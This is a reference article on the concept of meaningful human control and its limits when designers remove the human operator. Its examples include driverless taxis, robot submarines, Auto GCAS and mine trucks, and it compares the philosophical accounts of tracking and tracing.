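# When removing the human operator is itself the goal: limits of meaningful human control in safety-critical automation

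## What is meaningful human control, and what does it mean to remove the operator?

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, not machines, stay in control of grave decisions and remain answerable for them. Two machines illustrate the difficulty with this demand. One is a robot submarine that surveys the seabed with nobody aboard and no radio link to the ship that launched it. The other is a taxi that collects a passenger in city traffic with nobody in the driver's seat. The builders of both deliberately left out the operator, the person who runs or supervises a system while it works and can intervene in what it does.

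A rule that "a human must be in control" is awkward for both the submarine and the taxi, but for different reasons. As Albrecht, Braun and colleagues explain in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, water absorbs radio waves, cables reach only so far, and messages sent by sound arrive late. If the rule required a person to follow each of the submarine's decisions, it would in practice keep the vehicle on a cable or forbid the dive. Somebody in an office could in principle watch the taxi's every turn over a mobile connection, but the company wanted a car without a driver, and a rule that puts a driver back, whether in the seat or at a desk, defeats that purpose. Albrecht and colleagues even write that meaningful human control "loses applicability" wherever removing the operator is an advantage in itself.

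Regulators have already had to address driverless taxis. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that the regulation requires these systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

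### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a short policy paper on weapons by Article 36, a British group that works to prevent harm from weapons. The group published it in London on 23 April 2013, the day the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched, according to Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

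The paper tried to pin down what the British government meant when it told Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note seemed to conflict with that promise. It described a drone that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal, provided someone could show that the system applied the laws of war properly. If the promise and the note were compatible, "human control" meant very little. Article 36 pointed out that nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters at all, so setting parameters could hardly be enough to count as human control.

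So the group added an adjective and an object: *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*. It named three minimum requirements.

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate knowledge of the target area, of why a particular object came up as a target, of the aims of the mission and of the weapon's likely effects.
- **Action.** A human operator has to start the attack by a positive act.
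- **Accountability.** The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

One attack may include several targets. But if a weapon carries out several attacks, each of which needs its own timely consideration, control over them stops being meaningful.

To be meaningful, control has to amount to more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to, as Article 36 (2015) put it in a later briefing. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) credit the group with the first use of the phrase and describe the same arrangement in a thought experiment. A person sits in a room and presses a button each time a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires the weapon without knowing what it is aimed at or why.

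By May 2014 the phrase "meaningful human control" was a major theme at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, but there was less agreement on what it meant than on using it. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of such weapons, wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a stone can't be called back after it is launched.

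Meanwhile, people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Smith (2016) notes in *Controlling Humans and Machines* that they had begun to speak of control over "weapon systems", or over a weapon's critical functions. The change matters a good deal outside warfare, because a car makes no attacks. Anyone who asks for meaningful human control over a car has to say whether the person should control the decision to put the car on the road, the trip, the lane change, or the half-second in which the car brakes or doesn't.

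*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extended the idea of meaningful human control from weapons to self-driving cars. It set two conditions, tracking (the system responds to the relevant human reasons) and tracing (someone can trace its behaviour back to a suitable person). Albrecht and colleagues, who apply the idea at sea, also find it in the literature on automated decision-making. They criticise writers for often failing to specify whether the control is for safety, responsibility or something else. Governments also treat fields differently. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compared two American departments and found that the defence department asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, while the transport department had stopped assuming that an automated vehicle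 needs a human driver.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three terms describe how closely a person is involved in a machine's decisions. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines use all three, and the terms' meanings vary slightly across the literature.

A human is *in the loop* when they can intervene in, or must approve, each of the system's decisions. The crew of a Reaper, an armed drone that British forces flew over Afghanistan, is an example. In a parliamentary answer that Article 36 quotes, the British government said that every use of the drone's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew.

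A human is *on the loop* when they monitor the system and can step in. At least 30 countries own defensive weapons of this kind, Horowitz and Scharre report, to protect ships, vehicles and bases against missiles and rockets that may arrive too fast for a person to respond. People set the rules of engagement, switch the weapon on, watch it work and can switch it off. They do not press a button for each target. (Albrecht and colleagues draw this category a little differently and also count intervention during the design of the system.)

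A human is *in command* when they decide whether, when and how to use the system but do not make its individual decisions. For example, the scientist who sends the submarine on its survey chooses the area and the date, and she can keep it on deck if she distrusts the weather. Once it has dived out of contact, she can do nothing until it comes back, so she is in command of the submarine but is not its operator. The submarine is an *operatorless system*, meaning that it is designed to do its task with no operator, although people may still design, license, dispatch, assist or stop it.

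Smith, a law professor who also works with engineers, criticizes casual use of "in the loop" and "in control" because listeners interpret the terms differently. When told that a car is under control, an engineer may picture sensors and actuators in a real-time feedback loop. A lawyer may think of authority that a person has granted to the machine, as a client would to an agent. The public may imagine runaway cars and killer robots.

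Lawyers also disagree about what control means. Two international treaties on road traffic require that drivers be able to control their vehicles at all times. On Smith's reading, a later amendment to one of them treats this requirement as met if the driver can override or switch off the systems that influence the vehicle's driving, or if those systems comply with international vehicle regulations. Smith also distinguishes being able to control something from actually controlling it, and American securities regulators define control as the possession of power, whether or not it is used. By that standard, a taxi passenger who can reach a stop button has some control over the car, although an engineer would not consider the passenger part of the feedback loop.

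### The levels of driving automation

According to Smith, SAE International avoided the word "control" for this reason. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the best-known classification of automated driving, instead describes who is supposed to do what. It sets out six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation).

At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system steers or manages speed; at Level 2 it does both, and the driver does the rest and supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is engaged, including watching the road, responding to what is there and planning manoeuvres. These higher levels differ in whether the person or the system responds when something goes wrong.

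iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, an international edition with equivalent content, gives examples. A Level 3 system driving in a motorway traffic jam meets a crash scene it cannot handle. It asks the person in the car to take over, keeps driving for at least several seconds, and relies on that person to respond. A Level 4 system that has a failure in a city centre must deal with it alone by turning on the hazard lights, moving to the side of the road, parking and summoning help. Level 5 works the same way, without Level 4's limits on where and when the system can drive.

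The important distinction for removing the operator is between Levels 3 and 4. Up to Level 3, the design requires a person who is ready to act, but at Levels 4 and 5 it does not, and the manufacturer may even prevent the people in the car from taking over, in order to reduce the risk of a crash. Choosing where and when to travel is not part of the driving task at any level, so a person can still be in command of even a Level 5 car.

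A level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and at Level 4 in a car park. It reflects the roles the design assigns to the human and the system, regardless of what either actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while a Level 1 system manages the speed is still the driver, but is neglecting that role.

The *operating domain* (in full, the operational design domain) is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. According to the law firm Sidley, the draft United Nations rules require a manufacturer to describe the domain's geographic limits, the type and condition of its roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A taxi service might confine its cars to the streets of one district in dry weather. A claim that these taxis need no driver would then apply only to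 that district in dry weather.

The standard defines the *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A vehicle enters it at the edge of its domain or after a failure. Drafting papers for the United Nations rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, use the phrase "mitigated risk condition", which is a slightly weaker claim. How much the condition reduces risk depends on the situation. The standard allows a car to stop in its own lane, leave moving traffic first, or drive itself back to its depot, and stopping in a live lane is plainly the worst of these. Outside road transport, the state need not be a standstill. A submarine that lost its bearings could abandon its survey and surface, where radio works again.

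### Three ways of taking the human out

"Removing the human" can mean moving people out of danger, taking them out of individual decisions, or no longer assigning one person to each machine. People often treat these as the same thing because driverless taxis involve all three, but each can happen without the others.

The Reaper's pilot is not aboard the aircraft and so cannot die if it crashes, but people still do the crew's work. A person decides on every use of its weapons, and a whole flight crew attends to a single aircraft. Horowitz and Scharre stress that such drones are remotely piloted, with relatively little automation, despite what headlines suggest.

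On some automatic train lines, including London's Docklands Light Railway, a computer drives while an attendant on board handles the doors and looks after passengers. In normal running, the train starts, accelerates and brakes without waiting for a human decision. But the attendant would be exposed to any collision, and each train still has its own attendant.

Suppose a freight yard removes only the operators' attendance. One supervisor looks after ten slow vehicles, and each vehicle halts at every crossing until she lets it continue. The yard no longer needs the attention of nine drivers, but the supervisor still makes every decision about a crossing, and she makes it on foot, where a vehicle could hit her.

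Real fleets of driverless cars go further than this imaginary yard, but they still need people. The standard that iTeh Standards publishes lists the work that remains: checking that vehicles are ready, dispatching them, authorising trips, handling emergencies and breakdowns, dealing with the police, and summoning or providing remote assistance (advice or permission given from a distance to a vehicle that still drives itself). Staff can spread this work across many cars because none of it involves driving.

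In the taxi from the beginning of this section, the driver is gone in all three senses, but the passenger and the pedestrians crossing in front are still in danger. The submarine carries nobody, yet a whole team may have attended to that one vehicle until it dived.

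## Why would a designer want no operator at all?

The submarine's builders left out the operator because communication under water is poor, while the taxi company hopes to avoid drivers' mistakes and wages. Other designers want to keep people away from danger, or need a reaction faster than a person can give. Each reason rules out a particular kind of human involvement but usually leaves others possible.

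### Human error

People who promote driverless cars often say that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. The number comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Between 2005 and 2007, its investigators went to crash scenes while the police were still there, interviewed drivers and witnesses, and inspected the vehicles and the road. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) scales up 5,470 of these crashes to an estimated 2.2 million nationwide. The investigators assigned the "critical reason" to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and could not determine it in the rest.

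A critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, often the last failure in a chain. Investigators normally chose one per crash. NHTSA warned in the same document against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

One crash in NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), an earlier report to Congress, illustrates the problem. A woman in a pickup truck tried to overtake a minivan in the rain, on a city highway that curved and then climbed. She lost control, hit a concrete barrier and bounced into the minivan. Her rear tyres had only 1/32 of an inch (0.8 mm) of tread left, and she had felt the back of the truck slip. The investigator listed the tyres and the wet road as associated factors, but gave the critical reason as the driver's decision to go too fast in heavy rain. NHTSA used the case as an example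 of a *vehicle* deficiency, but its coding places it among the 94% of crashes whose critical reason was assigned to the driver.

A computer driving that pickup would have had the same bald tyres on the same wet road. It might have driven more slowly, but only if its designers had made it do so.

The survey covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that brought out an ambulance and left a car or other light vehicle needing a tow. Investigators saw the vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily have missed a fault inside. The main problem, which even a perfect sample would not fix, is that a survey of crashes leaves out every crash that a driver prevented, for instance by braking when a child ran into the road. Removing drivers would prevent their mistakes but also stop them from preventing crashes, and the software that replaces them will make mistakes of its own. To find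 the net effect, researchers have to compare crash rates with and without drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) makes this comparison and reports that Waymo's driverless cars had a rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

The survey can still help to sort human errors into kinds. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, used its records to ask what would be left if cars merely saw better than people and never got drunk or fell asleep. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body. They imagined a future in which every vehicle drives itself, and, as IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) makes clear, the result also requires perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction.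 In 23% of crashes the only driver errors were failures to perceive something, and in another 10% the driver was incapacitated. The other 67% could still happen. Bad planning, such as speeding or an illegal manoeuvre, played a part in 41% of crashes, poor handling of the vehicle in 23%, and misjudging other road users in 17%. (These overlap, because one crash can involve several errors.)

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers, objected that designers can also make a car obey the law. It argued that counting crashes that involved speeding and other violations brings the avoidable share in the same study to about 72%, according to Fudzilla's *Self driving cars will only stop a third of US crashes*. The two sides disagree less than their numbers suggest, because Mueller and colleagues also concluded that the outcome depends on whether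 designers put safety ahead of a passenger who is in a hurry. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) cites a figure in between, with about half of crashes coming from overt errors such as impaired driving or breaking traffic rules. All of these figures were calculated by subtracting crashes from the human record without adding any that the machines would introduce, so they are not forecasts.

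Waymo stands to gain from high estimates of human error, but its own researchers warned in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that such statistics may inflate expectations of what driverless cars can achieve at first. In 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, they counted 47 less severe collisions or contacts, 18 of them real and 29 from "what if" simulations. Driverless cars still share the road with other people, whose rule-breaking and poor driving contributed heavily to these events.

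The 94% figure also affects what governments do about roads. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, called NHTSA's use of the figure on its website misleading and dangerous (TTNews, *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*). She objected that it relieves the transport department, and everyone else except drivers, of responsibility for safety. NHTSA promised to change the wording. Homendy told Streetsblog (*'It Ain't 94 Percent'*, 2022) that her own investigators also look at the vehicle, the road and the regulator's oversight.

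If a machine does drive better than people, though, human error is a reason against discretionary override, in which a person may replace the machine's choice with their own whenever they see fit. If the person's judgement is usually worse, such overrides will do more harm than good. Human error is a much weaker reason against a passenger's stop button that only makes the car pull over, since the main harm from pressing it needlessly is delay. It is no reason to stop city officials from deciding which streets the taxis may use.

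### Exposure to harm

People on board can be harmed in an accident as well as cause one. For this reason, Albrecht and colleagues think removing them is especially desirable on the high seas and under water. If a crewless survey boat sinks in a winter storm, no crew drowns, however poor its software is.

A designer may remove a boat's crew so that nobody aboard can be killed, even though a crew keeps a lookout, puts out fires and restarts a failed engine. Suppose a boat with four people aboard has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of sinking with all hands. The expected loss is 4 × 1/1,000, or 0.004 deaths a year. Without a crew, expected deaths aboard fall to zero, even if sinkings become five times as common because nobody is there to fix the engine. But a drifting boat can hit another ship, and somebody may have to go out in the same storm to tow it home. Some of the crew's risk has then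 moved to other people, and a company that counts only deaths aboard its own boats will miss it.

Danger is a reason to keep people off the vehicle, but not to let the machine make its own decisions. A pilot ashore who steers the boat over a satellite link is as safe from drowning as one who leaves the steering to software, just as the Reaper's remote crew are safe from a crash.

Remote steering needs a good link because a pilot ashore would want live pictures, but Albrecht and colleagues note that little bandwidth is available at sea. If a boat steers itself because the link can't carry those pictures, the lack of bandwidth is why it has no operator, even if the company cites storms.

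### Speed

A disoriented, distracted or unconscious fighter pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force estimates that such collisions cause 75% of F-16 deaths but only 26% of F-16 aircraft losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System*. The difference makes sense because pilots don't eject if they don't know they are about to hit the ground.

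The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes over the controls to prevent these crashes. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it with Lockheed Martin, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that it can prevent 98% of them.

It uses GPS to locate the aircraft and a digital terrain database to scan the land around the aircraft's present and projected position. According to AFRL, it starts a recovery "at the last instant" at which the aircraft can still avoid the ground. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Asia Times reports that the pilot gets control back once the jet is at a safe altitude.

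The late start matters to pilots because they often fly low on purpose, and software that pulled up early would keep interrupting ordinary manoeuvres. But a system that waits until the last instant leaves no time for anyone to approve the pull-up.

In two incidents over a Nevada training range, the software rescued pilots who had passed out from the forces of a hard manoeuvre. In Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives*, the Air Force Safety Center says the software engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other. A jet losing height at 200 metres a second (an assumed figure) covers 2,600 feet in about four seconds, and the pull-up itself uses some of that height. A controller on the ground would have had to notice, understand and respond in less time than that. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

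Before the Air Force adopted the software, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and recorded no failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters. The command also reports an estimate by a researcher named Mapes that each dollar spent on the software would save $65 worth of aircraft.

In its latest count, on an undated page, AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count listed ten aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives a higher total of 12 F-16s and three F-22s, but this is a press figure. Any such count involves some judgement because a pilot might have woken in time to pull up himself, though that is very unlikely for a pilot unconscious in a dive at 2,600 feet.

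Other forces are adopting the system. The US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that Taiwan plans to equip all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028. Taiwanese lawmakers pressed for the upgrade after a jet disappeared in January 2026. However, the air force thinks a computer failure may have caused that crash, and it is far from clear that Auto GCAS would have helped.

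An F-16 with Auto GCAS still has an operator. The pilot flies it for all but a few seconds and can override the automatic recovery, according to a Defence Blog account that draws on the manufacturer. Taiwan's version alerts the pilot first and acts only if he does not respond. The lack of time rules out making the system wait for the pilot's approval, but a conscious pilot can still stop the recovery.

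### Broken communication

The submarine's designers may have nothing against supervision. Their problem is seawater, which conducts electricity. A radio wave drives electric currents in the water and loses its energy as heat. Its strength falls to about 37% over a distance that physicists call the skin depth, then to 37% of that over the next skin depth, and so on. In seawater, up to frequencies of roughly 100 megahertz,

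skin depth in metres ≈ 250 / √(frequency in hertz).

At one megahertz, in the band of AM radio, the skin depth is 25 centimetres. Ten metres down, the wave has passed through 40 skin depths and has about four billionths of a billionth of its original strength. At 10 kilohertz the skin depth is 2.5 metres, and about 2% of the wave's strength remains at ten metres. But a frequency this low carries very little data and needs an enormous aerial to transmit.

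Sound travels much further under water, at about 1,500 metres a second. If a vehicle sends a question to a ship and waits for the answer, the message has to cover the distance twice:

delay = 2 × distance / speed of sound.

Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a signal takes 13.3 seconds to reach a vehicle 10 kilometres away and return, not counting the time the operator needs to think. Radio in air would make the same round trip in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

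If the person on the ship takes 20 seconds to look at the data and decide, the vehicle waits about 33 seconds for an answer. At two metres a second it travels some 67 metres in that time, so it could hit a rock before the person has identified it. The vehicle could stop for each answer, if the current allowed, but it would then get only about 108 answers an hour. For an answer to arrive within two seconds, the ship must be no more than 1.5 kilometres away, even if the person takes no time to decide.

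The scientist cannot supervise the vehicle while contact is lost, but before the dive she can choose the area, set the maximum depth and specify the conditions under which the vehicle must give up and surface. While the vehicle is within range of sound, she may also be able to send it a short command to abort, which would take about seven seconds to arrive from 10 kilometres away.

### Cost and staffing

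Mining companies in Western Australia run driverless haul trucks in remote iron-ore pits, on roads closed to the public. They do this partly because mistakes around such large trucks are dangerous, and partly to save on wages.

Taking drivers out of the trucks saves a mine a large amount of money only when one controller looks after several trucks. In an example with round numbers, not taken from any company's accounts, a mine runs 50 trucks day and night. Each truck needs a driver for 168 hours a week, so if drivers work 42 hours each, the mine needs four per truck, or 200 in all, not counting cover for leave. If the company moved those drivers to desks in Perth to steer the trucks by remote control, they would be safe and could go home after work, but the company would still be paying 200 of them. If each controller looked after ten trucks, the mine would need five controllers at a time,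 or 20 in all.

How many trucks a controller can look after depends on how often the trucks need help. If each one needs a person twice an hour for three minutes, ten trucks take up the controller's entire hour. In practice the limit is lower, because calls come at irregular times and trucks stand idle while they wait. If better software reduces the calls to one per truck every two hours, the same controller could in principle serve 40 trucks, but she would know much less about what any one of them was doing.

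Truck makers and mining companies have an interest in announcing large savings. Theirs may be the only figures available, but a reader should check what they include. A company can easily count the wages of the 180 drivers who left and omit the cost of the engineers, the radio network and the crew who go out to restart stranded trucks.

Cost keeps the mine from assigning a controller to each truck. The mine can still afford a controller who approves rare and serious decisions, and it can give everyone who works in the pit a way to stop the trucks. A regulator can also overrule a cost limit, unlike a physical limit such as the speed of sound in water. A law could require one controller per truck, and the company would then pay for them or go back to drivers.

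### How much human control each reason leaves

The table below is this reference's own analysis. It takes each reason alone, although most real systems have several.

| Reason for removing the operator | Case | What it excludes | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Driverless car | Discretionary override, if the machine's judgement really is better | A stop button; limits on where and when the car may drive |
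| Exposure to harm | Crewless boat | Presence on board | Full remote control |
| Speed | Auto GCAS | Approval in real time | A veto; rules set in advance; control before and after |
| Broken communication | Robot submarine | Supervision while contact is lost | A mission plan; conditions for giving up; review afterwards |
| Cost | Mine trucks | One-to-one attention | One person for many machines; approval of rare decisions |

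Albrecht and colleagues describe removing the operator as "an advantage in itself", adding in brackets "for reasons of safety, efficiency or otherwise". But removal for safety or efficiency is a means to those things. There are few cases where removal is itself the goal. Perhaps a passenger who likes to ride alone is one, though even she may not mind if an engineer can stop the car remotely.

How much human control can remain depends on why the designer wants to remove the operator. Danger to people aboard justifies an empty boat, but a company needs a further reason to refuse to let anyone steer it from the shore. When several reasons apply, together they rule out more kinds of control. The submarine faces danger and loses contact during a dive, so nobody can be aboard or supervise the dive, and human control has to come almost entirely from the plan. For the taxi, the reasons are human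 error and cost, which count against letting a person grab the wheel at will and against assigning a separate watcher to each car. They still allow a few people in an office to respond to cars' requests for help.

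## Can there be meaningful human control without an operator?

Whether the survey submarine's plan keeps it under meaningful human control depends on what that phrase requires. The *operator reading* requires a competent person to take part in the system's individual decisions, so a plan is not enough. The *system reading* allows designers, owners or regulators to have control, even if nobody is there when the system acts.

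### The argument that control and full automation conflict

Albrecht and colleagues, who published their paper at the German Aerospace Center in 2024, adopt the operator reading. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human control over a system is meaningful only if a person takes a significant part in its decisions and has the expertise to judge them.
2. Some systems are valuable because no such person takes part.
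3. Putting the person back would take that value away.
4. So for these systems, meaningful human control "loses applicability".

They require a person's involvement because they think the main purpose of meaningful human control is to make sure that somebody can fairly answer for harm. In their view, that takes an operator who is close to the individual decisions. Of the three kinds of oversight, they therefore think a human in the loop fits best, and a human on the loop can be enough where less is at stake ethically. A human in command doesn't qualify, because nobody controls the machine's individual decisions after its release. By this standard, even if the scientist chooses the submarine's survey area and date carefully, she is not in meaningful control of it.

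Albrecht and colleagues argue that a person added to approve the machine's decisions will either slow the system down or approve decisions without properly checking them. Suppose the software on a crewless ferry makes 120 course changes an hour, and an officer ashore needs two minutes to judge each one properly. If the ferry waits for her, it can make only 30 changes an hour. If it keeps its pace, she has 30 seconds for each change and approves most of them without knowing whether they are right. Albrecht and colleagues add that even an expert with enough time may defer to the machine because of automation bias.

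The dilemma is weaker if only a few decisions matter. Albrecht and colleagues themselves require a person's involvement only in "ethically weighty" decisions. If four of the ferry's 120 course changes fit that description, the officer needs eight minutes an hour to judge them, and the ferry loses little. But the software then has to identify those four and refer them to her. Whoever writes the referral rule decides which decisions she sees, so her control still depends heavily on the designers.

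Meaningful human control can still matter where it "loses applicability". Albrecht and colleagues reason that if responsibility for killing is non-negotiable, and only meaningful human control can secure it, then nobody should use fully autonomous weapons, because they are incompatible with such control. For cars and aircraft, however, they find it hard to name a remaining ethical barrier once somebody has clearly shown that the vehicles are safe enough. In that case they would drop the demand for meaningful human control and rely on other safeguards.

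### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) deny that meaningful control requires a person to take part in each decision. Albrecht and colleagues cite the paper but never discuss its two conditions, tracking and tracing. This is a serious omission, because if those conditions are right, the first premise is false.

The conditions come from a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. They argued that people are responsible for what they do only if they have "guidance control" over their actions, which requires two things. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that strong reasons to act differently would change the action in a wide enough range of circumstances. The process must also be the person's own, which means she accepts that it affects the world and that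 others may judge her for it.

An agoraphobic man may recognise that he has a reason to go outside, because someone in the street needs his help, but be unable to act on it because of his phobia. A brainwashed person's behaviour does respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the process through which people act can extend beyond one person's mind and include machines. When they apply Fischer and Ravizza's theory to such a process, responsiveness to reasons becomes *tracking* and ownership becomes *tracing*.

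They take the word "tracking" from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but it was tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have answered "wolf" for a husky in the snow.

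To meet the tracking condition, a system has to respond to both the relevant facts and the relevant human reasons. If either changed in a way that mattered morally, the system's behaviour would have to change accordingly.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame her for those effects. The model is a drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. If an earlier choice can make someone responsible for a later event, a system without an operator might be under the control of a person who made her decisions before it set off.

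Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly leave open whose reasons the system must track, except that the reasons must be human. A system can meet this requirement without always following its operator's reasons, so long as it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers, programmers or legislators. For example, a driverless taxi that keeps to the speed limit when a late passenger wants it to go faster tracks the legislators' reasons rather than the passenger's.

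Both accounts deny that someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in meaningful control, and both require a competent person somewhere. They disagree about when that person has to exercise her competence.

### One dive under both readings

Suppose a company sends a survey vehicle to map a cable route on the seabed in an area where fishing crews leave nets. The vehicle will be out of contact for six hours. The scientist who plans the dive knows from the test reports that the vehicle finds nets by sonar and roughly how often it misses one. She sets it to stay 50 metres away from any net and to surface if it loses track of its position, and she accepts that she will have to answer for any damage. In the third hour, the vehicle detects an uncharted net and goes around it, leaving a gap in the map.

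On the operator reading, the decision to go around the net was not under meaningful human control, because nobody took part in it or could have. This is true even though the vehicle did exactly what the scientist wanted.

The system reading gives a different verdict on the same facts. Without the net, the vehicle would have gone straight on, and if the scientist had asked for 100 metres it would have stayed 100 metres away. So it tracks both the facts and her reasons, and its behaviour traces back to her. (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their conditions necessary and don't claim that they are sufficient. Strictly, then, nothing in their account rules out meaningful human control here.)

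Now suppose the vehicle learned to recognise nets from sonar images that all showed sand, and misses nets lying on rock. The cable route crosses both sand and rock, but the only net on this dive lies on sand. The vehicle behaves exactly as before but fails the tracking condition, because a net on rock would not have changed its course.

Or suppose the manufacturer's engineers know about the problem with rock but expect customers to check the seabed first, while the scientist believes that the vehicle finds nets everywhere. Nobody meets both demands of tracing, because the engineers understand the vehicle but don't think they would be responsible for the damage, while the scientist accepts responsibility but overestimates the vehicle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and they conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap,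 where no person can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

Under the operator reading, all three dives had the same degree of meaningful human control, since no operator took part in any of them. Someone who holds this reading can still criticise the careless company, but not for having less control than the careful one. That seems a real weakness in a concept meant to guide the people who design and use such vehicles.

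### Is nearly everything under control, then?

The system reading may have the opposite weakness of being too easy to satisfy, because every machine has designers and nearly every machine has an owner. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of human decisions always leads up to the use of an autonomous weapon, so a chain of responsibility always exists. If such a chain were enough for meaningful control, requiring that control would not rule out any weapon that people deploy.

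Tracking and tracing are stricter than that, but perhaps not strict enough. A landmine has no operator after somebody lays it, and it explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier. Yet it can pass the tracing condition, because the person who laid it may fully understand what it does and know that others will blame him.

A landmine may pass the tracking condition too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with an autonomous weapon that she knows can't comply with the laws of war. They hold that the weapon meets both conditions for meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. They accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, which is coherent, since a murderer controls his knife. But by the same logic, a landmine passes if the person who laid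 it doesn't care who steps on it, so meaningful human control offers very little protection to a child who does.

Veluwenkamp (2022) proposes a stricter tracking condition. He distinguishes *motivating reasons*, the beliefs and desires that move a person to act, from *normative reasons*, the facts that count for or against an action. A woman who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take her umbrella but no normative reason. Researchers who developed the tracking condition had mostly written about drivers' intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that the condition has to concern normative reasons because Fischer and Ravizza's theory does. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons but lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop.

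On this version the landmine fails. A child's presence counts against an explosion whether or not the person who laid the mine cares.

But Veluwenkamp acknowledges that tracking can't be used to find out who is responsible for harm if all moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else in the same circumstances. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are like this. On their view, the net in front of the survey vehicle gives the scientist, the engineers and the regulator the same reason to want the vehicle to turn. If the vehicle responds to that reason, this shows that it is behaving well, but not whose control it is under. This is a problem for several supporters of the tracking condition, who wanted to use it to find out who is responsible.

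Veluwenkamp sees three ways out. Supporters can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would conflict with many moral theories. They can go back to motivating reasons, but then they lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or they can use tracing alone to decide who is responsible, which he finds most plausible. This seems the best of the three, but it depends heavily on finding a person who meets the tracing condition.

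In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025), a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, responds to the charge of breadth by contrast, calling it a key strength of the concept. Calvert sorts people by how close they are to the machine's operation. Users and remote supervisors are *proximal*, while designers, regulators and society at large are *distal* and exert control by changing the machine or the rules around it, such as through a software update or a new law. Other researchers propose certifying autonomous weapons and the people who oversee them instead of asking for meaningful human control. Calvert answers that certification is already part of such control, because the certifier is another human with a role in it.

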